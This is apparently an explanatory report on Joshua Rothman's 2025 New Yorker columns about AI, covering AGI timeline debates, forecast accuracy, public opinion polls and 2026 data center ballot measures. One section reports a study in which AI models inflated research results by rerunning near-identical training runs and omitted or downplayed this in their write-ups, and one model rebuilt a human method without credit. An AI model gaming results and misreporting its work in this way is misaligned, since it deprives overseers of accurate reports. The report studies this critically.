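# Joshua Rothman's 2025 New Yorker columns on taking AI seriously

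## Rothman, his column and what he wrote about AI in 2025

Joshua Rothman is an American journalist on the staff of The New Yorker. His column, Open Questions, explores one general question per piece. Throughout 2025 he returned to artificial intelligence, asking whether people outside the technology industry take it seriously enough, what the point of effort is once a chatbot can do the job, and what happens to reading and to college. The best-known of these columns is "Two Paths for A.I." This report covers the others, the replies they drew, and the evidence on the questions they raised. It draws on Rothman's interviews and published discussion, not on the columns' full texts.

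### Some terms

Generative AI produces text, images, music or code on request. Most of Rothman's readers would have first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, which is also the one he mentions in his own anecdotes.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the tech critic Max Read, starts from the usual meaning, an AI system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. Read doesn't think the term means anything. He argues that there is no widely accepted, measurable definition, so nobody could announce that a system had reached AGI. He also objects to the idea of a single moment of arrival, like Dr. Frankenstein's monster waking up, because companies build AI systems, release them and work them into business and politics gradually. Even if he is right, the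 term is hard to avoid because, as he concedes, people in the industry use it, though two people who forecast AGI may be forecasting different things.

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and it is vague because AGI itself is vaguely defined. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein reported that people in AI labs and in government were telling him AGI was close. According to CJR, his sources' estimate was two to three years, or between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028.

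Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, often made by people who stand to profit. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026) links hype to uncertainty, since sensational stories spread when people don't yet know what a new technology will be able to do. Read illustrates the profit motive with OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. As the deal stood in April 2025, OpenAI could cut its ties with Microsoft once OpenAI's own board declared that it had achieved AGI, so Read thinks a journalist who treats AGI as real and imminent is doing the company a favor. The profit motive is a good reason to be wary of who is making a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

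### From the novel to Geoffrey Hinton

*Joshua Rothman* (Poole, 2025), an interview in the magazine *November*, gives the fullest account of his career and working method. Sophie Poole spoke with him in December 2024, before any of the 2025 columns came out, and the magazine published the interview on September 17, 2025, after most of them had. The interview is therefore good evidence of how he thinks a column should work, but not of what he thinks of the AI columns.

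Rothman grew up in what he calls a science household, with a mother who read a lot. He considered going into the sciences but majored in creative writing, and ran an internet business with his college roommates on the side. He then earned a doctorate in English. His dissertation was about philosophy of mind, which studies how thought and experience relate to the brain and body, and how its problems appear in novels. That work gave him a head start on the question of whether a computer could have a mind. In his 2025 columns, though, he mostly asks the more practical question of what people should do about AI, whether or not computers can have minds.

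He credits two of his Harvard teachers with the approach. Helen Vendler made students read a poem aloud with feeling and then explain why they had performed it that way, so that the poem became something a particular person had said in a particular situation. Philip Fisher taught novels as if they took place in the world the students lived in. Rothman's example is Kafka's *The Trial*, which seems abstract and mystifying until you read it as a story about suspecting that you might be guilty and finding that no one can tell you how not to be. He told Poole that his whole writing career amounts to doing what they taught him.

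He left academia partly because there were no jobs when he was finishing, around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, and partly because a scholar may spend five or ten years on one project. He wanted more variety, and he found that he wrote much faster with an editor and a deadline. In his first real job in journalism, at the Boston Globe, he wrote about ideas for the website two or three times a week, and the paper collected these pieces for its Sunday edition. An old biography, Carnegie Council's *Joshua D. Rothman*, says he also taught public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and lists him as archive editor at The New Yorker. He later became the magazine's ideas editor, and then a staff writer with a column. GoldLab Foundation's *Joshua Rothman* describes it as a weekly column about intellectual life.

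Rothman says that a publication often pursues a subject for a long time without telling its readers. In his description, the editor finds someone doing interesting work and helps put together what is in effect a syllabus of pieces. His own 2025 columns on AI could be read as such a syllabus, though he hasn't described them that way.

Rothman became the magazine's regular voice on AI with his November 2023 profile of Geoffrey Hinton, the centerpiece of a New Yorker issue on AI. Hinton is a computer scientist and the leading pioneer of neural networks, the programs, loosely modeled on the brain, that underlie today's AI. He quit Google to warn people about the risks of the technology he had helped create. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio program built around his conversations with Rothman, Hinton simplifies the brain to cells that go "ping". Each cell adjusts how much strength it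 gives to each incoming ping, and pings itself when it gets enough input.

Rothman worked through a textbook on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and took an online course in linear algebra before he felt ready to question Hinton, Chip Scanlan reported for Nieman Storyboard, a site about the craft of narrative journalism. A good part of the resulting profile, which ran to about 10,000 words, concerns Hinton's family. Hinton has married three times, two of his wives have died, and the first thing he told Rothman was that any profile would have to cover them. Rothman says that ten years earlier he would probably have written less about family life and more about the "heady" side. His columns also combine the two, drawing on his own household.

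### How a column works

Each column is roughly 2,000 words long, and by December 2024 Rothman had been writing one every week for about six months. He wants reading it to feel like overhearing an interesting conversation that reaches a definite point. He also wants readers to take away a "portable" idea, one they could explain clearly to somebody else. When he starts writing, he doesn't know whether he'll succeed. He can polish a profile for months, but the column is closer to a performance.

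Some of Rothman's columns begin with a bit of ordinary life that seems to lead to a larger subject. He gave Poole the example of "Why Can't You Pack a Bag?", since packing requires you to predict the future and to know what you can tolerate and what you'll enjoy. Others, such as "Should You Just Give Up?", on when effort becomes futile, begin with an old question that many thinkers have already addressed, which he then has to connect to something practical.

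Rothman includes domestic material partly to be friendly and partly to help get ideas across. He says Nietzsche's eternal return, the thought that you will live this same life over and over forever, sounds crazy, bloodless or arbitrary if you just state it. It strikes a person as powerful only in the right circumstances and with the right feelings, so a writer who wants to convey the idea has to supply those too.

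Rothman opens several of his 2025 columns with scenes from his own life, as the first lines reproduced in RealClearBooks' *Joshua Rothman*, an archive of links to his pieces, show. In January, his six-year-old son is in the bath, building cities out of foam blocks. In November, Rothman is working out an "interestingness ratio" to stop himself from droning on. The column that asks whether people take AI seriously enough opens at his in-laws' two-bedroom beach bungalow, in a condo development that has hardly changed in fifty years. In one of the AI pieces, he also gets ChatGPT to predict the course of a norovirus outbreak through his household, according to Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, a reprint of a hostile essay from the literary magazine n+1. The essay notes with some glee that he has put AI writing next to vomiting.

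Rothman admits to one of the method's drawbacks. He is always writing "we think this" and "you do that", and he told Poole that he knows there are plenty of reasons to object to it. He wants to reach a lot of people with pieces broad enough for anyone to find a way in, and he accepts that the result is occasionally a little cheesy.

The "we" seems fine for packing a bag, as nearly everyone has packed one. With AI, it has to include people in quite different positions, such as a chip investor, an illustrator who lives on commissions and a salaried magazine writer, and "are we taking this seriously enough?" may have a different answer for each. The n+1 essay makes a similar complaint about writers facing AI, saying that the threat "looms more distantly for some than for others", with specific reference to the security of a New Yorker staff job. The jab is fair, because the columns draw on Rothman's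 own days, which are not typical.

Rothman's approach has a second drawback that he doesn't mention. Writing profiles taught him that people differ a great deal, and he came to think that their ideas needn't compete, because each set of ideas may suit a certain type of person. So he tends to ask who an idea is for rather than whether it is right. This is a humane way to write about how to live, but it works less well on forecasts. If one researcher expects AGI in two years and another expects it in twenty, at least one of them is wrong, however well each view fits its holder's temperament.

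He has also stopped relying on expertise for authority. His early journalism leaned on what he knew as a scholar, and he says he cringes to read it now. Writing about science taught him to value concision and clarity, and to try to write so that every reader can follow. His research for the Hinton profile shows that he knows the subject, but a 2,000-word column in this style is meant to get readers to think about where the technology is going, and answering that question requires other evidence.

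### The pieces

The exact dates below are the days on which RealClearBooks listed each piece, which can fall slightly after The New Yorker published it.

- "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" (April 2). Rothman urges people outside the tech industry to join the discussion of AGI. WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an episode of the magazine's radio program from the same month, introduces it as that week's essay.
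- "Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?" (spring). The title gives the question. The day is uncertain, but Truthdig puts the column a couple of months before the June one.
- "What's Happening to Reading?" (June 18). Rothman speculates that people may come to start with AI-made abridgments and variants of a text, and seek out the original only later, if at all. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, picked it out at the time and noted that it had more informed speculation in it than data.
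- "A.I. Is Coming for Culture" (August 29). Rothman asks what AI will do to a culture that social media has already shaped for decades, beginning with the solitary hour before dawn that he tends to lose to his phone.
- "Should College Get Harder?" (October 2). This one opens about twenty years earlier, with Rothman as a graduate student teaching a class in his university's observation room.
- "Is A.I. Actually a Bubble?" (December).

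The August piece may not count as a column, because The New Yorker also printed it as a magazine essay, *After the Algorithm* (Rothman, 2025), in the double issue of September 1–8. The two versions have the same opening paragraph. The piece is included here because it covers the same subject as the others. Rothman wrote at least one more AI piece in spring 2025, "Will A.I. Save the News?", which was out by early May.

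He was far from alone in this, even at his own magazine. By the n+1 essay's count, The New Yorker published more than a dozen pieces between April and July about generative AI and the dangers it poses to literacy, education and thought. They included one by the historian D. Graham Burnett on whether the humanities will survive and one by Hua Hsu on the end of college writing. The essay calls this genre the "AI-and-I essay," in which a writer tries out a chatbot, is impressed or unnerved, and describes the experience in the first person. Rothman's columns fit the description fairly well, but the April one differs in also taking a position on a factual dispute about how powerful these systems will get and how soon.

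## How soon, and how seriously: the argument over AGI timelines

Rothman's April column followed several months in which well-known journalists told their readers to pay more attention to AI. The first was Casey Newton, who writes the tech newsletter Platformer. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in December 2024, he sorted critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous, and sided with the second group. He relied mostly on evidence of use and spending, noting that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that tech companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He also kept a file of surprising applications, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

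Newton accused skeptics of fixating on AI's failures while its developers expand what it can do. His main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who liked to publish prompts that OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-4 got the old prompts right. Marcus replied that newer models had probably trained on his exact examples and would still miss slight variations. He also pointed out that rapid growth can slow, as it does in babies, who double in size every month or two only at first.

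In March 2025, Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, for the New York Times Opinion podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. The episode's "two to three years" figure is Klein's summary of what his sources had told him. Buchanan's own expectation was looser; according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. In the interview, he describes the Biden team as laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office.

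Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, made a prediction that is easier to check in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We’re Not Ready* (2025). He expected one or more companies to claim that they had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He also expected arguments about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought these mostly wouldn't matter.

CJR grouped Rothman with these three and described all four as calling for attention, particularly from progressive journalists and policymakers. The grouping is fair on the call for attention but looser on dates, because Rothman didn't offer one when he discussed the column on the radio.

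### Two scenarios and no date

In an interview that WNYC Studios broadcast, David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, suggested that Rothman was more optimistic than Hinton and asked why he was so calm about AI. Rothman said he wasn't, really. He was "pretty freaked out," but he thought there was no single answer to how the future would go, and he described two scenarios.

In the fast scenario, AI learns to improve itself, the technology arrives "next year or year after," and people have little chance to intervene. Remnick asked whether this was coming because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says it is. Rothman pointed instead to AI's self-improvement. He said this was the scenario that worried Hinton and that it was real. He added that a functional government would step in, but that we don't really have one.

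In the slow scenario, people have time to agree on boundaries and write them into law. His example was a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children.

The phrase "next year or year after" describes only the fast scenario and isn't Rothman's forecast. He gave no odds on either scenario, and his main recommendation doesn't depend on them. On his account, a public discussion of AI would achieve little if the fast scenario is true, but it could achieve a lot if the slow one is. So the discussion is worth starting now unless you are nearly certain of the fast scenario.

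The same reasoning explains how he can be frightened without naming a date. A chance of losing control of a technology within two years would frighten most people, whether it was one in five or one in two. Some of his worries don't depend on how fast AI advances. He told Remnick to expect the country with the best AI to have the best robot army, and he worried about an AI deciding the length of a prison sentence or who qualifies for Medicaid.

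The odds of the fast scenario start to matter once you want to do more than talk. If they are a few percent, child-protection laws are a reasonable place to begin. At fifty percent, those laws are nearly irrelevant, and the priority should be slowing the labs down. Rothman offers no plan for the fast scenario, only the wish for a better government, so his position depends more on the forecasts than his refusal to give a date suggests.

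### Max Read's objections

Read made his case against AGI talk at more length in his newsletter, Read Max, the week Klein's interview came out. He uses AI to transcribe audio, finds wholesale contempt for it annoying, and thinks its output has become much more reliable since 2022. But he wishes journalists would stop using the phrase "artificial general intelligence."

He thinks that nobody has defined AGI and that nobody could, because intelligence is a social and cultural concept whose meaning shifts, so there is no fixed threshold for a machine to reach. People use the term for the birth of a superintelligence, for software that can do "email jobs," and for the point when AI companies stop losing money. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also used a financial definition. According to the tech news site The Information, it tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits,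 the maximum due to OpenAI's earliest investors.

A forecast like Klein's could turn out true on one meaning of AGI and false on another, which is a serious problem for it. Roose partly avoids this problem by predicting what companies will claim. It barely affects Rothman's two scenarios, because the fast one depends on whether AI can improve itself, and researchers can test that without defining general intelligence.

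Read also has a practical objection to the idea of a single moment of arrival, because it leaves people waiting for "a kind of eschatological product announcement." Before it comes, they can only prepare, and afterward they are no longer in control. Rothman's fast scenario fits this description. His slow scenario is close to Read's view, in which existing institutions shape how the technology develops and what it does. Read also likes to compare AI to the printing press, which would make AI hugely important without its being a new intelligence. Still, he is objecting to the effects of talking about a single moment of arrival, and a story that makes people anxious and passive can also be true.

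His point that predictions of AGI help companies raise money applies to anyone who makes AI sound powerful, including Rothman. Read adds that a small number of bosses, politicians and investors will decide whether AI replaces people's jobs, and that journalists still have some influence over them. An executive who keeps reading that AI can do anyone's job may cut staff before it can do theirs. This version of the complaint seems more worrying to me because it could happen even if nobody is lying.

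Read suspects that these columnists are mostly arguing against a dismissive mood on social media. He told CJR that he doesn't think journalists have been underestimating AI. He said the most prominent tech columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times had done a lot to drive the latest round of hype. In his newsletter, he notes that Newton names Marcus as a skeptic while conceding that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake and sucks. Klein doesn't name any skeptics.

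This objection causes the most trouble for a column called "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" If "we" means people who write about technology for a living, the answer in April 2025 was already yes. But Rothman was mainly addressing people outside the industry, and Read's evidence about columnists doesn't show whether those people were paying attention.

Finally, Read distrusts the sources. Insiders had been whispering about imminent breakthroughs for years, he writes, and even the smartest of them don't have much credibility on timelines. Klein's forecast relies almost entirely on such people, while Rothman's position doesn't. Marcus also rejected the date. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, he found Klein too certain that AGI was imminent but completely agreed that it would matter a lot when it came. Someone with that view could accept Rothman's slow scenario and most of his advice.

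Read made one empirical claim of his own about the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. He said there was growing evidence that it was slowing, but this turned out to be wrong.

### How the forecasts fared

As of December 2026, nobody can score Klein's forecast, because its window doesn't open until spring 2027. But it is possible to check whether AI has moved faster or slower than people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He looked at predictions from AI experts, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events. He also scored his own, including several he made for a forecasting panel he joined in August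 2025.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
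| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, a better guess was six to 18 months. He also finds that events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress.

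The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

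So the insiders Read distrusted predicted the pace of progress better than almost anyone, at least over these 18 months. Read's complaint about their earlier record may still be right, since Todd doesn't go back that far. Todd also has a stake in the conclusion, because he was accused of buying into CEO hype in 2025. But he does report one of his own forecasts that may prove too high, that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

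A more important qualification is that most of his examples are test scores and sales. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A reader who ignored Klein, Roose and Rothman in spring 2025 because he expected the economy to look much the same in late 2026 would have been right about the economy.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speedup would last, so he often chose a forecast between the two possibilities, and the speedup lasted. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale. When progress is exponential, going from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

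The first results of the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) looked like excellent news for skeptics. The index consists of 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare this with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

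In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 1.7 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables and missing pieces in 36 percent. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the company's newest models that November, gives a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the record from thirteen months earlier.

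It doesn't follow that AI can do 41 percent of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or being part of a team, and each of their projects comes with a complete brief, which most employees don't get. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

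### Can AI improve itself yet?

Results on freelance projects and office tasks are weak evidence about Rothman's fast scenario, which requires AI that is good at AI research. Epoch tested that ability more directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe giving two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on AI training chips, with no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a human-invented technique in which an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes, which was too recent for either model to have read about.

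On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by luck. The transcripts show that both recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

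Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, so their task was closer to following a known method, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up. The models evidently have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was only one task, with one human invention to match. AI can also greatly speed up research by helping human researchers, without ever running a project alone. But the result is decent evidence that the self-improvement in Rothman's fast scenario hadn't taken off by October 2026. Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating AI research, though they also call progress exceptionally fast.

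The misleading write-ups slow work down for now, because a person has to check everything. If models become good enough to do research without help, such write-ups would make it harder to see what the models were doing and step in. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published new tests of the abilities that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these abilities are already becoming harder to measure.

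## Who should have a say: public complacency and the lesson of the phone

Rothman's advice that people outside the tech industry start talking about AI rests on a comparison with the smartphone. He made it in his WNYC Studios interview with Remnick. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Everyone has lived through a technology that worked its way into daily life and replaced old habits with new ones.
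2. People let it happen and waited to see the results. Rothman's own school district was still discussing a phone ban in 2025, about eighteen years after the first iPhone.
3. AI will reach further into people's lives than the phone did.
4. This time people know what to worry about, so they can think ahead, "which we've never done before."
5. They should therefore say now what AI should and shouldn't do.

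Rothman supports the third step with a point about control. On a phone, an algorithm selects what competes for your attention, and it favors whatever is provocative, contentious or alarming. He expects something similar from automated government, which is why he worries about sentencing and Medicaid. The robot armies he warned of are already partly real, since the US government has a research program on automated fighter planes.

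The comparison with phones fits some of these cases better than others. It fits a chatbot that poses as an adult to a child, which Rothman would like the law to forbid, because the child can meet it on a phone before any parent notices. It fits less well when a computer refuses someone Medicaid, because they can't opt out of that decision the way they could, at least in principle, put down a phone. The history of the phone also offers little guidance on robot armies, because people don't adopt them as a personal habit.

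### Why humanists, teachers and parents

Remnick asked whether thinking ahead meant leaving moral philosophy to the people who build the technology, such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Earlier in the same program, Huang's biographer Stephen Witt had said that Huang thinks arguing against AI is as pointless as arguing against electricity. Witt also said that when he pressed Huang with a 1964 clip of Arthur C. Clarke talking about machines smarter than people, Huang started screaming.

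Rothman said that people like Huang have the job by default. He partly blamed himself, saying that as "a humanist who works in media" he ought to think harder about what AI should do in his own world and then talk about it.

His main example was schools. He said that many people who work in AI see the school as a century-old institution that could go away, perhaps with better learning as a result. He called this a "narrow aperture" for thinking about what schools do and how children live. The point seems to be that technologists can judge whether a program teaches fractions well, but teachers and parents know more about what else a school is for, which isn't a technical question. Rothman doesn't want screens to replace teachers, and he thinks teachers and parents need to say so.

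This is a good argument for including them, although he doesn't name any of the technologists who would do without schools. It applies less well to the fighter planes. Parents and magazine writers have no special knowledge of those, so the only case for giving them a say is that they are citizens.

### Remnick's objection

Rothman admitted that it sounds ridiculous to tell people to make their voices heard against a technological juggernaut. But "right now we haven't tried," he said, and there wasn't enough discussion of AI. Remnick suggested that people haven't tried because they feel helpless, given how complex the technology is and how little political influence they have over it.

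"Absolutely," Rothman answered, and he pointed to the phone bans as evidence that people aren't totally powerless. He was dismayed that the discussion had started so late, but he hoped that people who had "touched the hot stove of the phone" would now stay away from the greater danger of AI.

So "we haven't tried" came before the objection and doesn't answer it. If people are silent because they feel powerless, telling them they've been silent won't help. An example of ordinary people getting their way might, and the phone ban is a small one. A school board can ban phones because it runs the schools, and for the same reason it can refuse to replace teachers with screens. Rothman's answer therefore works for the example he dwells on most, but not for military robots or for how a company trains its models, because no school board controls those.

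Even in schools, AI is harder to keep out than phones, because it comes on the schools' own computers. AI tools are pre-installed on the Google Chromebooks that many children take home, according to WNYC Studios' *AI Creeps Into the Classroom*. About 80 percent of teachers in a national survey said their schools had Chromebooks.

### Was the public complacent?

The title "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" suggests that the answer is no, though Rothman didn't accuse anyone of complacency on the radio. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, published relevant evidence the same week. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Pew polled both groups in the second half of 2024 and drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.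 The expert figures represent only those who replied.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Want more control over AI's use in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
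| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public was already much more worried than the experts. But like the public, most of the experts wanted more control for themselves and didn't trust the companies, which complicates Rothman's picture of technologists. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies.

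Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series of results. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent the following summer. It has barely changed since, and was again 52 percent in June 2026, in a sample of 3,488. The rise in concern came well over a year before Rothman's column, and concern was about as common after it.

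More specific fears have grown. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. In a February survey of 5,119 adults reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 2 percent said it was too slow.

None of this shows how much people know about AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a sample of 5,023, reports that 95 percent of adults had heard at least a little about AI by June 2025, but people can hear about AI without knowing much about it. In February 2026, about half of adults said they didn't use chatbots at all, and one in ten weren't sure whether they had ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The public and the experts also disagree about which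 jobs are at risk. In the 2024 surveys, 62 percent of experts but only 33 percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers.

Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to discussion. Someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them and never bring it up at a school meeting. The surveys are strong evidence that the public wasn't indifferent to AI, but they do little to weaken Rothman's narrower complaint that there was too little discussion.

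They also lend some support to Remnick. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen to 67 percent. People who are worried and expect little help from the government sound more discouraged than complacent, though Pew did not ask whether they felt able to act themselves.

### The data center votes

By 2026 Americans had found a part of AI they could vote on, the data centers that house its computers. Data centers had already come up in the November 2025 elections. Fortune (2025) cited a poll in which only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, but noted that no exit polls yet showed whether the issue had affected how people voted.

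On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against the industry. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 successful measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The one result in the industry's favor came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

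*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

Mahoney (2026) points out in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. This is better evidence against powerlessness than anything Rothman had in April 2025, when he could draw only on a discussion about phones.

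But the measures were about buildings. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the proposal described by Ballotpedia would require voters' approval for any project over $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former General Motors site, where a developer wanted to put an $8 billion data center campus. The same rule would apply to a shopping mall above that price. None of the 41 measures settled whether a chatbot may pose as an adult or whether a computer may set a prison sentence.

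Many of the voters' reasons were local too. They worried about electricity, water, noise, and the land these sites take up. Jamil Davis, who organizes Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also connects the votes to a longer fight by Black environmental groups, who want a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighborhoods.

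Other reasons had more to do with AI or with the tech industry in general. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus group participants call data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Some wondered whether the centers would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. The feeling he described is close to what Remnick had described.

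It is hard to say how much of the vote was about AI itself, since someone who fears for her job and her water bill casts the same ballot as someone who fears only for the bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which over half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but the data center measures did not cover that question.

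The votes could still affect AI's progress, whatever the voters intended. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria on data centers might affect about 45 percent of planned US expansion. Casey Newton is more skeptical of bans, noting in a column summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) that companies can move construction to other states or countries, "or even into space."

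### AI in the midterms

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped fuel their victories, but Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

The polls also seem to conflict. Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent. Yet in an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both figures could be right, because a voter has only one top reason but can call several things major factors, and the NBC figure includes data centers, which raise worries about bills.

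Hashim's view looks more convincing for the national result. Even Newton, who considers discontent with Big Tech a powerful part of the story, says voters also punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. A candidate's shift on data centers didn't reliably predict the outcome either. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania won, although Mamo noted that both had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

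By Gage's count, groups that favor AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds accounted for $44.4 million of the $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums), so the campaign wasn't simply a contest between unorganized citizens and rich companies.

There is no evidence that Rothman's column influenced any of this. People outside the industry did speak up, as he had advised, but most of them started with a local building site rather than a general discussion of what AI should do.

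Buchanan's respondents did want action. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. There is less agreement on what a crackdown should involve. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, spoke on the same Newsweek webinar as Buchanan. He said he understood starting with kids, as Rothman's example of a law does, but thought things were moving too fast for that. He wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before release. Mamo admitted that nobody has a robust set of answers on jobs yet.

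Newton draws a less hopeful lesson from the phone than Rothman does, which is that plenty of discussion can still produce no law. Americans argued about social media for years after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, which left the matter mostly to judges and juries. Hashim expects AI to go differently, with a bill in early 2027 that includes tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

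## What is left for people to do: effort, reading and culture

In his spring 2025 column "Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?", Rothman asks what work is for if a machine can produce the result, and he returns to the question in his pieces on reading, college and culture. A law that stops chatbots from posing as adults can't give a student a reason to write an essay that a chatbot would write for her in ten seconds.

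### Why do the work?

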